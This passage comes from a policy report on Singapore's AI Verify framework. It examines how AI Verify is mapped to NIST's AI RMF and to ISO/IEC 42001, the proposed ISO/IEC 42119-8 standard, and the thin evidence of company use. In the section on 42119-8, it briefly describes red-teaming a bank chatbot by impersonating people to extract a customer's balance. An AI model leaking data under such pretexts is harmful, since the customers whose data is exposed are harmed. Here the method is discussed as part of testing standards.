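| Fairness | 11 | 5 of 11 |
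| Transparency | 9 | 5 of 13 |
| Robustness | 9 | 3 of 10 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Explainability | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Human agency and oversight | 1 | 1 of 9 |
| Reproducibility | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| **Total** | **274** | **58 of 112** |

Four checks receive almost a quarter of the citations. Accountability 9.10.1, on feedback from users and others, is cited 19 times. Safety 4.9.1 and 4.9.2, on tracing where AI-generated content came from and testing how well the tracing works, have 16 and 15 citations. Accountability 9.5.4, on managing incidents, has 15.

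AI Verify's coverage of third-party risks expanded considerably between the two tables. The new table links the 17 actions now in the third-party row, GOVERN 6, to nine checks, most of which are new or much expanded. Safety 4.5.2 calls for contracts that assign liability to suppliers and for a fallback if a supplier's system fails. The table cites it for all seven actions on contingency plans. Data governance 8.5.1 covers third parties' intellectual property, which the 2023 row left out. The X-ray hospital would therefore get much better guidance from the new table.

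The second mapping includes the technical tests, which the first left out. Its table cites all three tests for generative AI, 12 times in total, though the AI RMF still has no toolkit of its own.

The heavy use of a few checks comes largely from how IMDA wrote them. Check 9.10.1 combines many separate activities. According to the AI Verify Foundation's text, the company should, among other things, engage outsiders before and after deployment, make its outreach representative, set aside time and resources, test whether its user instructions are adequate, develop metrics for the feedback, and keep up with emerging best practices. In NIST's Profile, testing the user instructions is a separate action (MS-2.8-004).

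The maker of a customer service chatbot might survey users before and after launch and change a few of the chatbot's answers in response. The maker could then reasonably answer Yes to 9.10.1, because the evidence for that check is a record of engagement and of how the company used the feedback. The crosswalk connects that Yes to 19 NIST actions, and for 18 of them it cites no other check. One of the 18 is the test of user instructions, which the maker may never have run. An American customer would have to read the documents behind the Yes to find out whether the maker had run it.

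A company can't measure its coverage of the Profile by counting linked actions. All 212 actions have a link, so a company that answered Yes to the 58 cited checks would appear to have covered all of them.

The 2023 table cited reproducibility in 11 of its 19 rows, and human agency and oversight in 13. Citations for reproducibility then fell to zero, partly because IMDA had moved some of the reproducibility items to other principles. This doesn't mean that NIST has no interest in reproducibility. The Profile also leaves out some relevant outcomes, including MAP 3.5 on human oversight.

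Some of the fall comes from which checks the table links to the actions. Action GV-3.2-001 in NIST's Profile recommends policies for independent evaluations of generative AI. The table links it to Accountability 9.1.1, on the company's AI policy, although check 10.1.1, on independent oversight, seems a closer match. The table also links none of the 17 third-party actions to the check on verifying a vendor's accuracy claims, one of the two best matches in the 2023 row.

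The gaps matter most to a company that starts with the American framework, for example one that has carried out every action in the Profile and wants to know how much of AI Verify it has already done. The table cites 56 of AI Verify's 104 checks for generative AI. For the other 48, including all ten on reproducibility and eight of the nine on human oversight, the company would have to search its records without the table's help.

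The remaining two of the 58 cited checks are odd choices because the framework marks them as applying only to conventional AI. One is on identifying sensitive features such as race, and the other is on consulting affected communities about what counts as fair. In what seems to be a plain slip, the table also links MS-3.3-001, which concerns effects on social, economic and cultural groups, to AI Verify's check on the environment instead of the next one down, on people and society.

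### Why "related" does not mean "satisfies"

Both Singapore tables are crosswalks, the simplest of the several kinds of mapping described in IR 8477, NIST's 2024 guidance on mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents. A crosswalk records only that two items are related. A more detailed kind records whether one item equals, contains, falls within or overlaps with the other.

The difference shows up even where IMDA copied NIST's language. The 2025 table links two actions under MAP 1.1 to AI Verify's check 9.2.1. Here is the opening of MAP 1.1, from NIST's *Map*, next to the AI Verify outcome and the evidence that AI Verify Foundation lists for the check:

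| NIST outcome MAP 1.1 | AI Verify outcome 9.2 | Evidence for check 9.2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Intended purpose" | "Intended purposes" | Not listed |
| "potentially beneficial uses" | "potentially beneficial uses" | Not listed |
| "context-specific laws, norms and expectations" | "contexts specific laws, norms and expectations" | Norms and expectations |
| No equivalent | "interactions with the AI systems" | Users' interactions |
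| "prospective settings" | "prospective settings" | Not listed |

The two outcomes are nearly identical, but the evidence required for the check is narrower than either. The check refers the company to two safety outcomes that cover some of what is missing, including intended uses and impacts, but the applicable laws are not covered elsewhere. A firm that sells hiring software in several American states could record how recruiters use the product and what they expect from it, and answer Yes to 9.2.1, without working out which employment laws apply. It would then fall short of MAP 1.1. MAP 1.1 also lists further considerations, such as the assumptions behind the system's purpose and the metrics for testing it.

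Whistleblowing is a starker case. Action GV-2.1-005 in NIST's Profile recommends mechanisms to protect people who report that the organisation is breaking the law or endangering the public. The table links it to Transparency 1.6.1, which calls for a process for reporting harm, "including protection for whistleblowers". But the evidence for 1.6.1 is a process through which "end users and other external parties" can report. A complaints form on a website would fit that description without protecting an employee who fears dismissal.

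Other links are close to equivalent. The table connects all four of the Profile's actions on environmental impact to check 11.1.1. The evidence for that check includes the measurements of energy and water consumption that one of the four actions calls for. A company with those measurements could probably hand them over unchanged.

The table shows both kinds of link in the same way, so a reader can't tell the near-equivalents from the loose associations without opening both documents, which is much of the work the crosswalk was supposed to save. For every action in the Profile, though, the table still lists the one or two relevant checks among 112, which would otherwise be tedious to find.

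### What standing the tables have

NIST and IMDA describe the tables differently. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* describes its crosswalks as "submitted by the AI RMF user community". It lists NIST as the provider of the 2023 table and "Singapore / IMDA" as the provider of the 2025 one. NIST adds that a listing doesn't imply that NIST endorses the other framework or that either framework comprehensively covers the other.

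Before posting a crosswalk, NIST's staff check that it maps the AI RMF to something freely available, reflects the AI RMF accurately and contains no advertising. These conditions don't cover accuracy about the other framework, so NIST could have approved the 2025 table without confirming that it lists the right AI Verify checks.

Singapore puts more weight on the partnership. AI Verify Foundation's *News* presents the 2025 table as the product of "continued collaboration with US NIST" and as a sign that the two countries' frameworks are aligned. It cites Josephine Teo, the digital minister, as saying the mapping will make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries, although "obligations" is a strong word for two voluntary frameworks.

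Both accounts can be true, since NIST's staff may well have discussed or commented on a table that IMDA drew up. The change of provider suggests, but doesn't prove, that NIST did less of the work the second time.

The 2023 table is the better evidence of American interest because NIST put its own staff time into comparing its framework with Singapore's, which it doesn't do for everyone. NIST names itself as provider for only three of the 12 entries on its list: this table, one covering a draft ISO standard, and one covering a group of policy documents that includes the OECD's AI recommendation and the proposed EU AI Act. Korea and Japan have entries too, but NIST lists their own institutions as the providers.

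That is still far from accepting AI Verify results. Future of Privacy Forum wrote that the 2023 table shows how adopting one framework "can be used to meet the criteria of the other", and hoped it would lead to the two being used interchangeably. NIST's disclaimer doesn't support that claim, and there has been little progress toward interchangeable use. NIST issues no certificates under the AI RMF, so it has no procedure for deciding whether a set of AI Verify documents is good enough. American buyers may still accept or refuse them.

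Neither table shows reliance on AI Verify, because NIST has not based any decision on an AI Verify result. The tables also do not show that NIST has incorporated AI Verify. NIST links to it from an official website, but has not added any of AI Verify's methods to the AI RMF or told companies to use them.

### Changes to the AI RMF since 2025

NIST is now revising the AI RMF, the American half of the mapping. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework, according to a notice above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST's site still described the framework as under revision in 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have released a new version by early December. NIST will revise the Playbook, the framework's companion volume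 of suggested actions, after that version is released.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* announces a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Singapore has no crosswalk for that profile, which is reasonable while it is only a concept.

The revision will probably affect the 2023 table first. GOVERN 3 is entirely about "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and its row cites checks under eight of AI Verify's 11 principles. If NIST deletes or rewrites the category, those checks will be mapped to a category that no longer exists or has a different meaning. The effect on the 2025 table is harder to predict. Its four environmental actions are obvious candidates for removal, but the instruction that NIST describes names the AI RMF, not the Generative AI Profile.

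IMDA renumbered AI Verify in 2025, so five of the nine references in the third-party row of the 2023 table are now wrong. Accountability 9.5 used to cover third-party models and now covers internal roles. Transparency 1.1.2 used to cover privacy policies and now covers telling people that a product uses AI. Reproducibility 3.13 no longer exists. NIST's list marks an old ISO crosswalk as superseded but has no such warning for the 2023 table.

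The old numbers should still work with the AI Verify toolkit, which has kept the earlier checklist. But a bank that applies the current framework to an ordinary credit model has no up-to-date crosswalk to the AI RMF, because the 2023 table uses the old numbers and the 2025 table covers only generative AI. Neither NIST's list nor the Foundation's news page shows a replacement.

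## From mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 to proposing an ISO testing standard

Companies pay auditors to certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, but nobody certifies companies against NIST's framework. A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification would save some money if its auditor accepted an AI Verify document. In mid-2024 the AI Verify Foundation published a crosswalk between AI Verify and the ISO standard. Singapore later proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an ISO document on testing generative AI.

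### The 2024 crosswalk

The AI Verify Foundation's table sorts all 38 of the standard's Annex A controls into ten rows. Each of the groups A.2 to A.10 has one row, except A.6, on the AI system's life cycle, which has two. Each row lists the numbers of the related AI Verify checks but, as in the 2023 NIST table, doesn't show which check belongs to which control.

Some rows are useful anyway. Group A.7 has controls on data quality and provenance, and the AI Verify checks in that row include one on data quality and one on where data came from and how it has moved. A bank that recorded the sources of its loan data for AI Verify could very likely give an ISO auditor the same records.

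Three other rows, A.2 (AI policies), A.4 (resources) and A.9 (use of AI systems), cite only "Organisational Considerations", the temporary twelfth heading, which had no published checks under it. These rows contain 11 of the 38 controls in Annex A.

The table also leaves out clauses 4 to 10, the part of the standard that every certified organisation must meet.

### Impact assessment and use

Under the four controls in group A.5, a company should have a process for assessing an AI system's impacts, document the assessments, consider effects on individuals and groups, and consider effects on society. For example, a firm that sells software for marking school essays would ask whether the software gives lower marks to pupils who write in a second language, and how teaching would change if schools started training pupils to write essays that the software scores highly.

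The table links the four controls to two safety checks, 4.1.1 and 4.3.1, and to 11.1, the only check in the old list on societal and environmental well-being. Check 4.3.1 is about monitoring risks continuously. The essay-marking firm could reuse its records of those risks and of the software's wider effects, which would give it a decent start on A.5.

But the table puts AI Verify's fairness checks under A.6 and cites none of them in this row, although comparing error rates between native speakers and second-language pupils is an obvious way to find harm to a group. Microsoft's crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST lists on its site, links NIST's outcome on fairness and bias to two controls, both in A.5.

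The table links AI Verify to the Annex A controls on impact assessment but leaves out clauses 6.1.4, on planning, and 8.4, on carrying out the plans, which make the assessment compulsory. A company may omit an Annex A control if it justifies the omission, but it must meet every clause. The table also predates ISO/IEC 42005, a May 2025 guide to impact assessments that covers a system's foreseeable applications as well as the system itself.

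Group A.9 fares worse. Its three controls cover processes for using AI responsibly, objectives for responsible use, and the system's intended use. For example, a clinic that buys software to draft notes from consultations might decide which staff may use it, require a doctor to read every note, and forbid its use for diagnosis if the supplier built it only for note-taking.

The only AI Verify item in the A.9 row is Organisational Considerations 12.2, which the clinic would not have found in the checklist in 2024. The 2025 revision probably turned 12.2 into outcome 9.2. The evidence for that outcome, on users' interactions and expectations, helps with intended use but covers little of the clinic's rules for staff. AI Verify's checks on human oversight look like a better match for the rule about doctors, but the table lists them only under A.6.

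### Why a checklist can't replace a certificate

An AI Verify report covers one system, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI. A company with 40 models could complete the AI Verify checklist for only its best one. The crosswalk has no rows for several things a certification auditor would ask about: how the company decided which of the 40 models are in scope, whether it audits itself, and whether its managers review the findings and correct what went wrong.

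Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an outside auditor. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out the competence and rigour that certification bodies need when they audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. With AI Verify, a company assesses itself, and an auditor can use the supporting documents as evidence but still has to judge them.

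AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* claims that organisations can use the toolkit to "practically demonstrate alignment" with the ISO standard "without onerous cost", but gives no figures for time or money. In a questionnaire, the Foundation asks companies that have used AI Verify whether the testing took long, but the library includes no responses.

The claim is partly right. The software is free, and a company that has already completed the checklist can look up which of its records might serve for the other 27 controls. But "alignment" costs little largely because it leaves out the management system and the outside audit, which are probably the expensive parts. The toolkit also still uses the old list of 85 checks, so it has nothing for at least 11 controls. A fairer claim would be that AI Verify reduces the cost of preparing for parts of Annex A, though nobody seems to have measured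 the reduction.

The library also carries a statement from Wael William Diab, who chairs ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001. He praised the mapping as a sign of Singapore's "strong support in advancing global harmonisation" and of the growing number of countries using ISO/IEC 42001, but he didn't suggest that auditors should accept AI Verify documents. SC 42 also lists the mapping among its press coverage, but this is publicity and doesn't meet any of the four levels of uptake.

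### No sign of an updated table

IMDA renumbered AI Verify in 2025, but the Foundation doesn't appear to have updated the ISO crosswalk. Its library still has the 2024 version, even though it includes material from May 2026. This is weak evidence by itself, because the library also lacks the 2025 NIST crosswalk, which does exist.

A company that uses the old ISO table with the new checklist will find some of the same wrong numbers as in the 2023 NIST table, such as Accountability 9.5, which the ISO table lists under A.6.

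The revision improved the match with ISO/IEC 42001, but the old table doesn't show this. Item 12.7, which the table links to ISO's controls on AI policy, probably became 9.1, whose first check covers the company's AI policy. If so, and if 12.1 and 12.2 became 9.12 and 9.2, the revised framework has checks for all three of the table's empty rows.

Item 12.7 also suggests that ISO's text influenced AI Verify, as NIST's did. The 2023 NIST table stops at 12.6, and 12.7 first appears in the ISO table. IMDA may well have compared its checklist with ISO/IEC 42001, noticed that the checklist had no check on AI policy, and added 12.7 as that check.

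### Why mappings can't safely be chained

An ISO control and a NIST outcome that both relate to the same AI Verify check do not necessarily relate to each other. A company with an ISO certificate might assume that they do, and use the AI Verify crosswalks to work out which documents to send an American customer.

But this doesn't follow. A driving licence relates to the rules of the road and, as proof of age, to buying alcohol, but the rules of the road have nothing to do with buying alcohol. Similarly, one check can involve two subjects, and each framework may relate to a different one.

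For example, the ISO table links item 12.2 to A.9 and the 2023 NIST table links it to MAP 1, which implies that A.9 and MAP 1 are related. Microsoft's crosswalk allows a direct comparison. It uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and cites the guidance in Annex B, which is numbered to match the controls in Annex A, so B.9.4 corresponds to A.9.4.

In that crosswalk, the six outcomes under MAP 1 have 23 ISO references between them, only one of which is to A.9. It links A.9.4, on intended use, to MAP 1.4, on the system's business value. MAP 1.1, the outcome that best matches 12.2, is linked to clause 6.1.4 and all four controls in A.5, which concern impact assessment. MANAGE 1.1, on whether a system achieves its purpose and should go ahead, has the strongest link to A.9 because it is the only outcome linked to all three A.9 controls.

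If the American customer asks for evidence on MAP 1.1, a company that relied on the chain would send its rules on how staff use AI. A company that used the direct crosswalk would send its impact assessment, which is much closer to what the customer wants.

The two Singapore tables share five of the "Organisational Considerations" items, which imply six such links. Four of them also appear in the direct crosswalk:

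| Shared item | ISO group in Singapore's table | Closest NIST outcome | ISO references in the direct crosswalk | Implied link found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | A.4, resources | GOVERN 1.6 | All five A.4 controls | Yes |
| 12.2 | A.9, use | MAP 1.1 | A.5, clause 6.1.4 | No |
| 12.3 | A.6, life cycle | MAP 2.3 | A.6, A.7 | Yes |
| 12.4 | A.3, internal organisation | MAP 5.2 | A.6, A.8 | No |
| 12.4 | A.6, life cycle | MAP 5.2 | A.6, A.8 | Yes |
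| 12.5 | A.6, life cycle | MEASURE 3.2 | A.6, clause 10.1 | Yes |

The link through 12.1 works. The three through A.6 are less impressive, because that row covers seven controls, from design documents to event logs, and a link to any of them counts. The direct crosswalk has slips too, listing GOVERN 5.2 twice and once labelling the control on AI policy "Customers". Still, two failures in six is too many for a company deciding what to send a customer, especially when a direct crosswalk is available.

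### The Hiroshima code and ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation

No public mapping seems to exist between AI Verify and the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Foundation's library has no such mapping, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* does not mention AI Verify. Under that framework, companies answer structured questions about matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The first round, launched in February 2025, produced 25 reports. Version 2.0 is also open to companies that deploy AI built by others, as many of AI Verify's intended users do, so a mapping would be more useful now than when the code came out.

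Singapore has a more substantial programme for ISO/IEC 42001, which EnterpriseSG leads. It consists of national adoption, in which a country's standards body issues an international standard as a national one, and accreditation, in which an accreditation body uses ISO/IEC 42006 to assess the firms that audit and certify companies. This is separate from the Foundation's accreditation of firms that test AI systems. EnterpriseSG and IMDA's joint release of April 2026 has no figures for accredited certifiers or certified companies, and no indication that an AI Verify report counts towards a certificate. A certificate issued under the programme would therefore be evidence that a company uses ISO's standard, not AI Verify.

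### What ISO/IEC 42119-8 would cover

The proposed document's subject is "quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI". These systems take written prompts and reply in writing, and include chatbots, summarisers and code generators. "Quality" includes safety. The document does not cover image or voice generators.

*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page on which Britain's standards body, BSI, invited comments on the proposal, gives the reasons for it. Testing methods for generative AI are fragmented, and industry, including model developers, is increasingly asking for common ones. The existing ISO documents on testing AI apply to every type of system and give little specific guidance on testing chatbots, whose possible answers vary far more than those of a model that approves or rejects loan applications.

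The document covers two main methods, benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, testers compare a system's answers with criteria set in advance. For example, they might ask a bank's chatbot 500 questions about fees and count the correct answers. In red teaming, testers adapt their prompts as they go. They might pose as a customer's worried relative, then as a bank employee, to see whether the chatbot reveals the customer's balance. The proposal presents the methods as complementary and would explain the strengths and limits of each.

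Red teaming here means attacks through prompts only. The proposal excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model. The proposed standard would also include guidance on interpreting and documenting results.

The proposal is for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that excludes technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This limits how far the document can provide the "reproducibility and comparability" that EnterpriseSG and IMDA expect from it. Suppose the bank's chatbot leaks personal data in 1% of attempts. A tester who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no leak, while one who makes 500 has less than a 1% chance. Both could follow the document, and the first would probably report a clean result. Good rules on documentation would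 at least let the bank see that the first tester had made only 50 attempts.

### How much of AI Verify it carries over

According to the joint release, ISO/IEC 42119-8 builds on the AI Verify toolkit, IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications based on language models, and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing programme. The toolkit is the least obvious fit of the three, because it tests only conventional models, while the proposed document covers systems that generate text.

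The proposal doesn't mention AI Verify. The tools it names are Moonshot, from Singapore, and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute. It also cites joint testing exercises by a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024 and February 2025, and a Japanese guide to red teaming. Singapore's experience with generative AI probably shaped the text more through Moonshot and the testing exercises than through AI Verify.

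The proposed standard most clearly resembles AI Verify in its approach, as both leave the numbers to the user and rely on good documentation. If ISO publishes the document in anything like its proposed form, Singapore's ideas about testing generative AI will have reached incorporation, the fourth level of uptake. That wouldn't mean ISO had adopted AI Verify's 11 principles, checklist or toolkit.

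### How far the proposal has got

ISO gives each project a stage code, which rises as the document nears publication. The examples below come from the work programme that ISO publishes for SC 42:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Committee members vote on whether to start the project. | A planned guide to assessing AI life cycle processes |
| 20 | A working group writes a draft. | 42119-8; 42119-7, on red teaming |
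| 30 | The committee studies a committee draft. | 25568, on the risks of generative AI |
| 40 | National bodies vote on a draft International Standard. | 25059, on quality models for AI |
| 50 | Members vote on the final draft. | 42119-3, on verification and validation |
| 60 | ISO publishes the document. | 42119-2, an overview of testing AI |

According to ISO (2025), an International Standard needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote at stage 40, and again at stage 50. But ISO/IEC 42119-8 skips stage 40 because it is a Technical Specification, a less formal kind of document that suits subjects still in development.

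ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the committee created the 42119 series in October 2024 with two parts. The committee also requested twelve-week votes on several other new projects at that meeting, each with a draft outline and a nominee for project editor. Objections are common in these votes. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all objected to launching a project on the quality of generative AI output, but it went ahead.

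The vote on Singapore's proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body, DIN, dates the start of the project to 12 September 2025. EnterpriseSG and IMDA announced that Singapore had "put forward a new international standard" on 20 April 2026, seven months after that start date.

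By late 2026 the proposed standard still seems to have been at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. According to ISO's project page, a working group has prepared a draft. The committee's formal consultation, the final vote and publication are still to come. Proposers choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months on ISO's form. Counting from September 2025, that would put publication between March 2027 and September 2028, but SC 42 projects often run late. One of the two original parts of the 42119 series needed a nine-month extension in 2024.

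The joint release calls the document the first international standard "of its kind" for testing generative AI. This is defensible if "of its kind" is read narrowly, since SC 42 already had a project on evaluating language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, which also covers chatbots and is further along. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes guidance on the risks of generative AI as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing the technology. The guidance's title matches that of ISO/IEC 25568, which is at stage 30, ahead of Singapore's project. The Singaporean and Chinese claims can both be true because one concerns testing and the other governance. Xinhua also ran a headline that day crediting China with leading 78 international AI standards.

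### Mapping a standard and writing one

The Foundation could publish its ISO crosswalk without a vote by ISO's members. The crosswalk left ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged and required no changes from anyone outside the Foundation. Writing a standard takes years and requires agreement from countries with their own methods to promote. In September 2025, SC 42 had 49 members with full voting rights, 26 observers and 61 active projects.

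Singapore can propose text for ISO/IEC 42119-8 but doesn't control the drafting. A joint group of SC 42 and SC 7, the software engineering committee, is drafting it, and both of the group's leaders in 2025 came from the United Kingdom. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is also contributing. It describes the document as covering what makes a benchmark useful, a rather different emphasis from safety testing.

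MLCommons also reports that Parts 2 and 3 of the 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. AI Verify has no such citation. A citation in an ISO document is much better evidence of incorporation than a crosswalk on the Foundation's own website.

Singapore had a good chance to make its case when it hosted SC 42's plenary on 20–24 April 2026, the committee's first meeting in Southeast Asia. Alongside the plenary, the organisers ran training for ASEAN members with the American National Standards Institute, and ISO held a workshop for officials from 15 countries. The Foundation held its own event, with a panel on putting standards into practice through Singapore's Sandbox. Over 250 experts were expected to attend the plenary, but SC 42's plenaries usually draw about 250 people, so the figure is not evidence of interest in Singapore's proposal.

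If the document is published, a company in Japan or Germany that has never heard of AI Verify could follow a method that Singapore helped write. It could run the tests with Inspect or its own software. That would be a success for Singapore's policy, but the company would have less reason to use Singapore's tools.

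## What is known about companies' use of AI Verify

Singapore's government doesn't appear to have published a count of the companies that use AI Verify. The public record consists of the Foundation's member list, a few accounts from companies that tried the framework, and some signs of interest from regulators and software vendors.

### Membership

In about early 2024, IMDA reported that the AI Verify Foundation had seven premier members and more than 60 general members. The general membership has grown since. The Foundation's *What our general members say* lists members' reasons for joining, in roughly alphabetical order. An earlier version of the page had 37 statements from the start of the alphabet to the Business Software Alliance, and a later one has 51. Most of the alphabet comes after that point, so the total must now be well above 60.

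Of the 14 newcomers in that period, 11 appear to sell AI testing, governance or compliance services, from the large inspection company Bureau Veritas to small firms such as AgenticAssure.ai. The other three are the insurer AIA, Alibaba Cloud and the software company AvePoint. Firms that sell assurance have an obvious reason to join, since they can meet customers and influence the tests they hope to be paid to run. The growth is therefore better evidence that the assurance industry is expanding than that companies are testing their own AI.

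None of the 51 statements describes a system the member has tested with AI Verify. Amdocs, which supplies software to banks and other companies, comes closest by promising to embed the toolkit in its services.

Members of the AI Verify Foundation don't own it. Its charter gives premier and general members only the rights in their membership agreements, not the rights of a company's legal members. Representatives of the premier members can amend the charter by a two-thirds majority, without a vote by the general members.

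Membership has some value as a credential. In August 2025, Dell Technologies cited its founding membership in a press release about its AI work in the region. But a company can cite its membership without having tested anything.

### How many companies have tried it

IMDA says that the 2022 pilot "attracted the interest" of more than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM. This is the figure that most resembles a count of users, but it doesn't separate companies that finished a report from those whose interest could have been no more than an email.

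Official wording about the earliest testers has become firmer. The 2022 launch statement covered companies that had "tested and/or provided feedback". IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore*, last updated in March 2026, says that eight of the organisations IMDA consulted on the design, including Google, Meta and DBS Bank, "have tested AI Verify" and provided feedback. Either all eight ran tests, or some only provided feedback and the newer wording is inaccurate.

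If the later wording is right, at least 12 organisations have tried AI Verify, counting those eight and the companies with published accounts. The 12 named organisations include companies that tried a prototype once and at least one that continued to use it.

Jean See, a member of parliament, asked the government how it planned to ensure that companies with AI-driven business models enrolled in the AI Verify Foundation. The Ministry of Communications and Information's reply of 6 November 2023, *MCI's Response to PQ on Encouraging Companies to Enrol in IMDA's AI* (2023), described AI Verify as voluntary and named one early adopter, the hiring software company X0PA. It gave no count of users, and no later official figure seems to exist.

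### The published accounts

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* lists seven stories. Five are about companies that tried AI Verify themselves: Dell, IBM, Singapore Airlines, X0PA and STRIDES Digital, a business arm of the Singapore transport company SMRT. The sixth features Resaro, a testing firm, for contributing to open-source development. The seventh covers Resaro's test of Singapore Airlines' generative AI search assistant, a kind of system the AI Verify toolkit can't test.

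Singapore Airlines and X0PA had tested AI Verify before the pilot began, so at most three of the more than 50 interested companies have a story on the list.

**Singapore Airlines** tried AI Verify on Joey, a chatbot it built in-house and launched in April 2021 to answer employees' questions about human resources. According to AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*, Joey uses a language model to find and rank relevant documents and FAQs for each question. AI Verify's technical tests didn't support this kind of model, so the airline used the testing framework and its process checks where it could.

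The airline spent a "substantial amount of time" learning how AI Verify organised its principles, working out how they applied, setting up a test environment and documenting the findings. It then added checks on relevant principles at different stages of its AI development. It also improved its model card, a short document that describes a model, and added a visual aid showing how well a model could be explained.

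These changes affected only procedures and documents, but they suggest that a checklist can be useful even when the software isn't. The account contains no mention of a fault in Joey, an improvement in its answers or a difference in how well it served different groups of staff.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* now includes a testimonial from the airline under the heading "Faster and more seamless than before". The airline calls the toolkit "a great starting point" because of its checklist. The testimonial doesn't mention that the airline couldn't run the toolkit's technical tests on its chatbot.

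**X0PA** provides the best evidence of continued use. Its model helps employers predict which applicants will make a shortlist. The company tested an early version of AI Verify in 2022 and contributed to the version the government launched. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, X0PA spent about two weeks learning the tool's input requirements and outputs, then built a process to convert its data into AI Verify's format so that it can check for bias at any time. It was still running fairness checks when the Foundation published the account.

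X0PA also said that fairness measures helped it identify where bias might arise and choose training inputs, but the account gives no results. To judge whether the tests helped, a reader would need to know which groups X0PA compared, which measures it used, and how large the gap between groups was before and after any change.

Even if X0PA published the results, they would need careful reading, because the account doesn't explain what X0PA used as the correct answers. Suppose an employer used to shortlist 40% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, and a model learned to copy those decisions exactly. If the test treated the old shortlists as correct, the model would make no errors for either group, so every gap in error rates would be zero even though qualified men would be twice as likely as qualified women to be shortlisted.

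IBM tried AI Verify on credit risk. According to AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify*, IBM said the tests for robustness, explainability and fairness, which are the toolkit's only technical tests, could benefit from international help because the science was young. IBM still called AI Verify a good start and planned to support the framework in its own AI governance platform.

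STRIDES Digital piloted the toolkit in June 2023 on a model that predicts how busy electric vehicle charging points will be. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the framework helped the company handle data responsibly and use AI for legitimate purposes, but this description is too general to show what changed.

### Why success stories are weak evidence

The Foundation introduces the stories as showing how companies "have benefitted", so companies that tried AI Verify and gave up are unlikely to appear. The Foundation also appears to write at least some of the stories itself. When X0PA AI announced that it had joined the Foundation, it invited readers to see "the case study that they wrote about us".

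IBM and X0PA both have their own reasons to praise AI Verify, which they helped develop or steer. IBM is a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, and X0PA sells a product whose customers worry about bias.

The Foundation's questionnaire for new stories makes the problem worse. It covers which system a company tested, what difficulties the company had, what it learned and what it did afterwards, but not the test results or whether a customer, auditor or regulator read the report. A company could answer every question fully without providing evidence that the system improved or that anyone relied on the results.

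The accounts are also dated. Singapore Airlines, X0PA, IBM and STRIDES Digital all describe early versions from 2022 or 2023, so their experience provides little information about the current toolkit or the checklist revised in 2025.

X0PA AI markets its AI Verify self-assessment as a certification. Its *AI as a Service* tells customers that the company is "certified by AI Verify", which it describes as an organisation that ensures honesty and ethical use. Elsewhere, X0PA AI calls itself the first hiring technology platform to achieve "AI VERIFY certification". But AI Verify has no pass mark and companies assess themselves, so customers can't treat the claim as evidence that X0PA AI passed an independent test.

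X0PA has also turned the 11 principles into a sales tool. Its *Enterprise ATS Ethical AI Standards Assessment* is a questionnaire that employers can use to assess their current recruitment software in 15 to 20 minutes. One question is whether recruiters can easily override the AI's recommendations. The employer then gets a list of gaps and recommendations that feature X0PA's products. X0PA evidently thinks AI Verify's name helps it sell software, which is modest evidence that buyers value the name.

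### Use that nobody can see

AI Verify is open-source software, so companies can use it without telling anyone. A bank could download the toolkit, test a credit model on its own computers and show the report only to its risk committee. IMDA could keep track of participants while companies had to join the pilot to get the toolkit, but it lost much of that ability in June 2023, when it published the code for anyone to download. The lack of a user count is therefore not evidence that there are few users.

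The code repository gives only partial evidence of how widely AI Verify is used, because a tool with few contributors can still have many users. Around the beginning of 2024, when the toolkit was at version 0.10, it had only 14 active contributors, excluding automated accounts, and they changed the code infrequently. That is a small group for a project meant to draw on developers around the world.

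Download figures would also be hard to interpret. Automated systems often download a package again whenever they rebuild a program, so one developer can generate hundreds of downloads, but a large company might download a package once and share it among 50 teams. The Foundation's 13 packages on PyPI also include Moonshot, its tool for generative AI, so a combined total wouldn't measure use of the AI Verify toolkit.

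Some companies may also run the Foundation's tests through another vendor's product. H2O.ai, a machine-learning company, agreed in 2024 to contribute code and benchmarks to Moonshot and to support Foundation-recommended tests on its own platform, according to *H2O.ai collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation*. IBM and Amdocs announced similar plans for AI Verify. If they followed through, their customers could be using parts of it without appearing on any list. But the announcements don't show that the vendors added these features or that customers use them.

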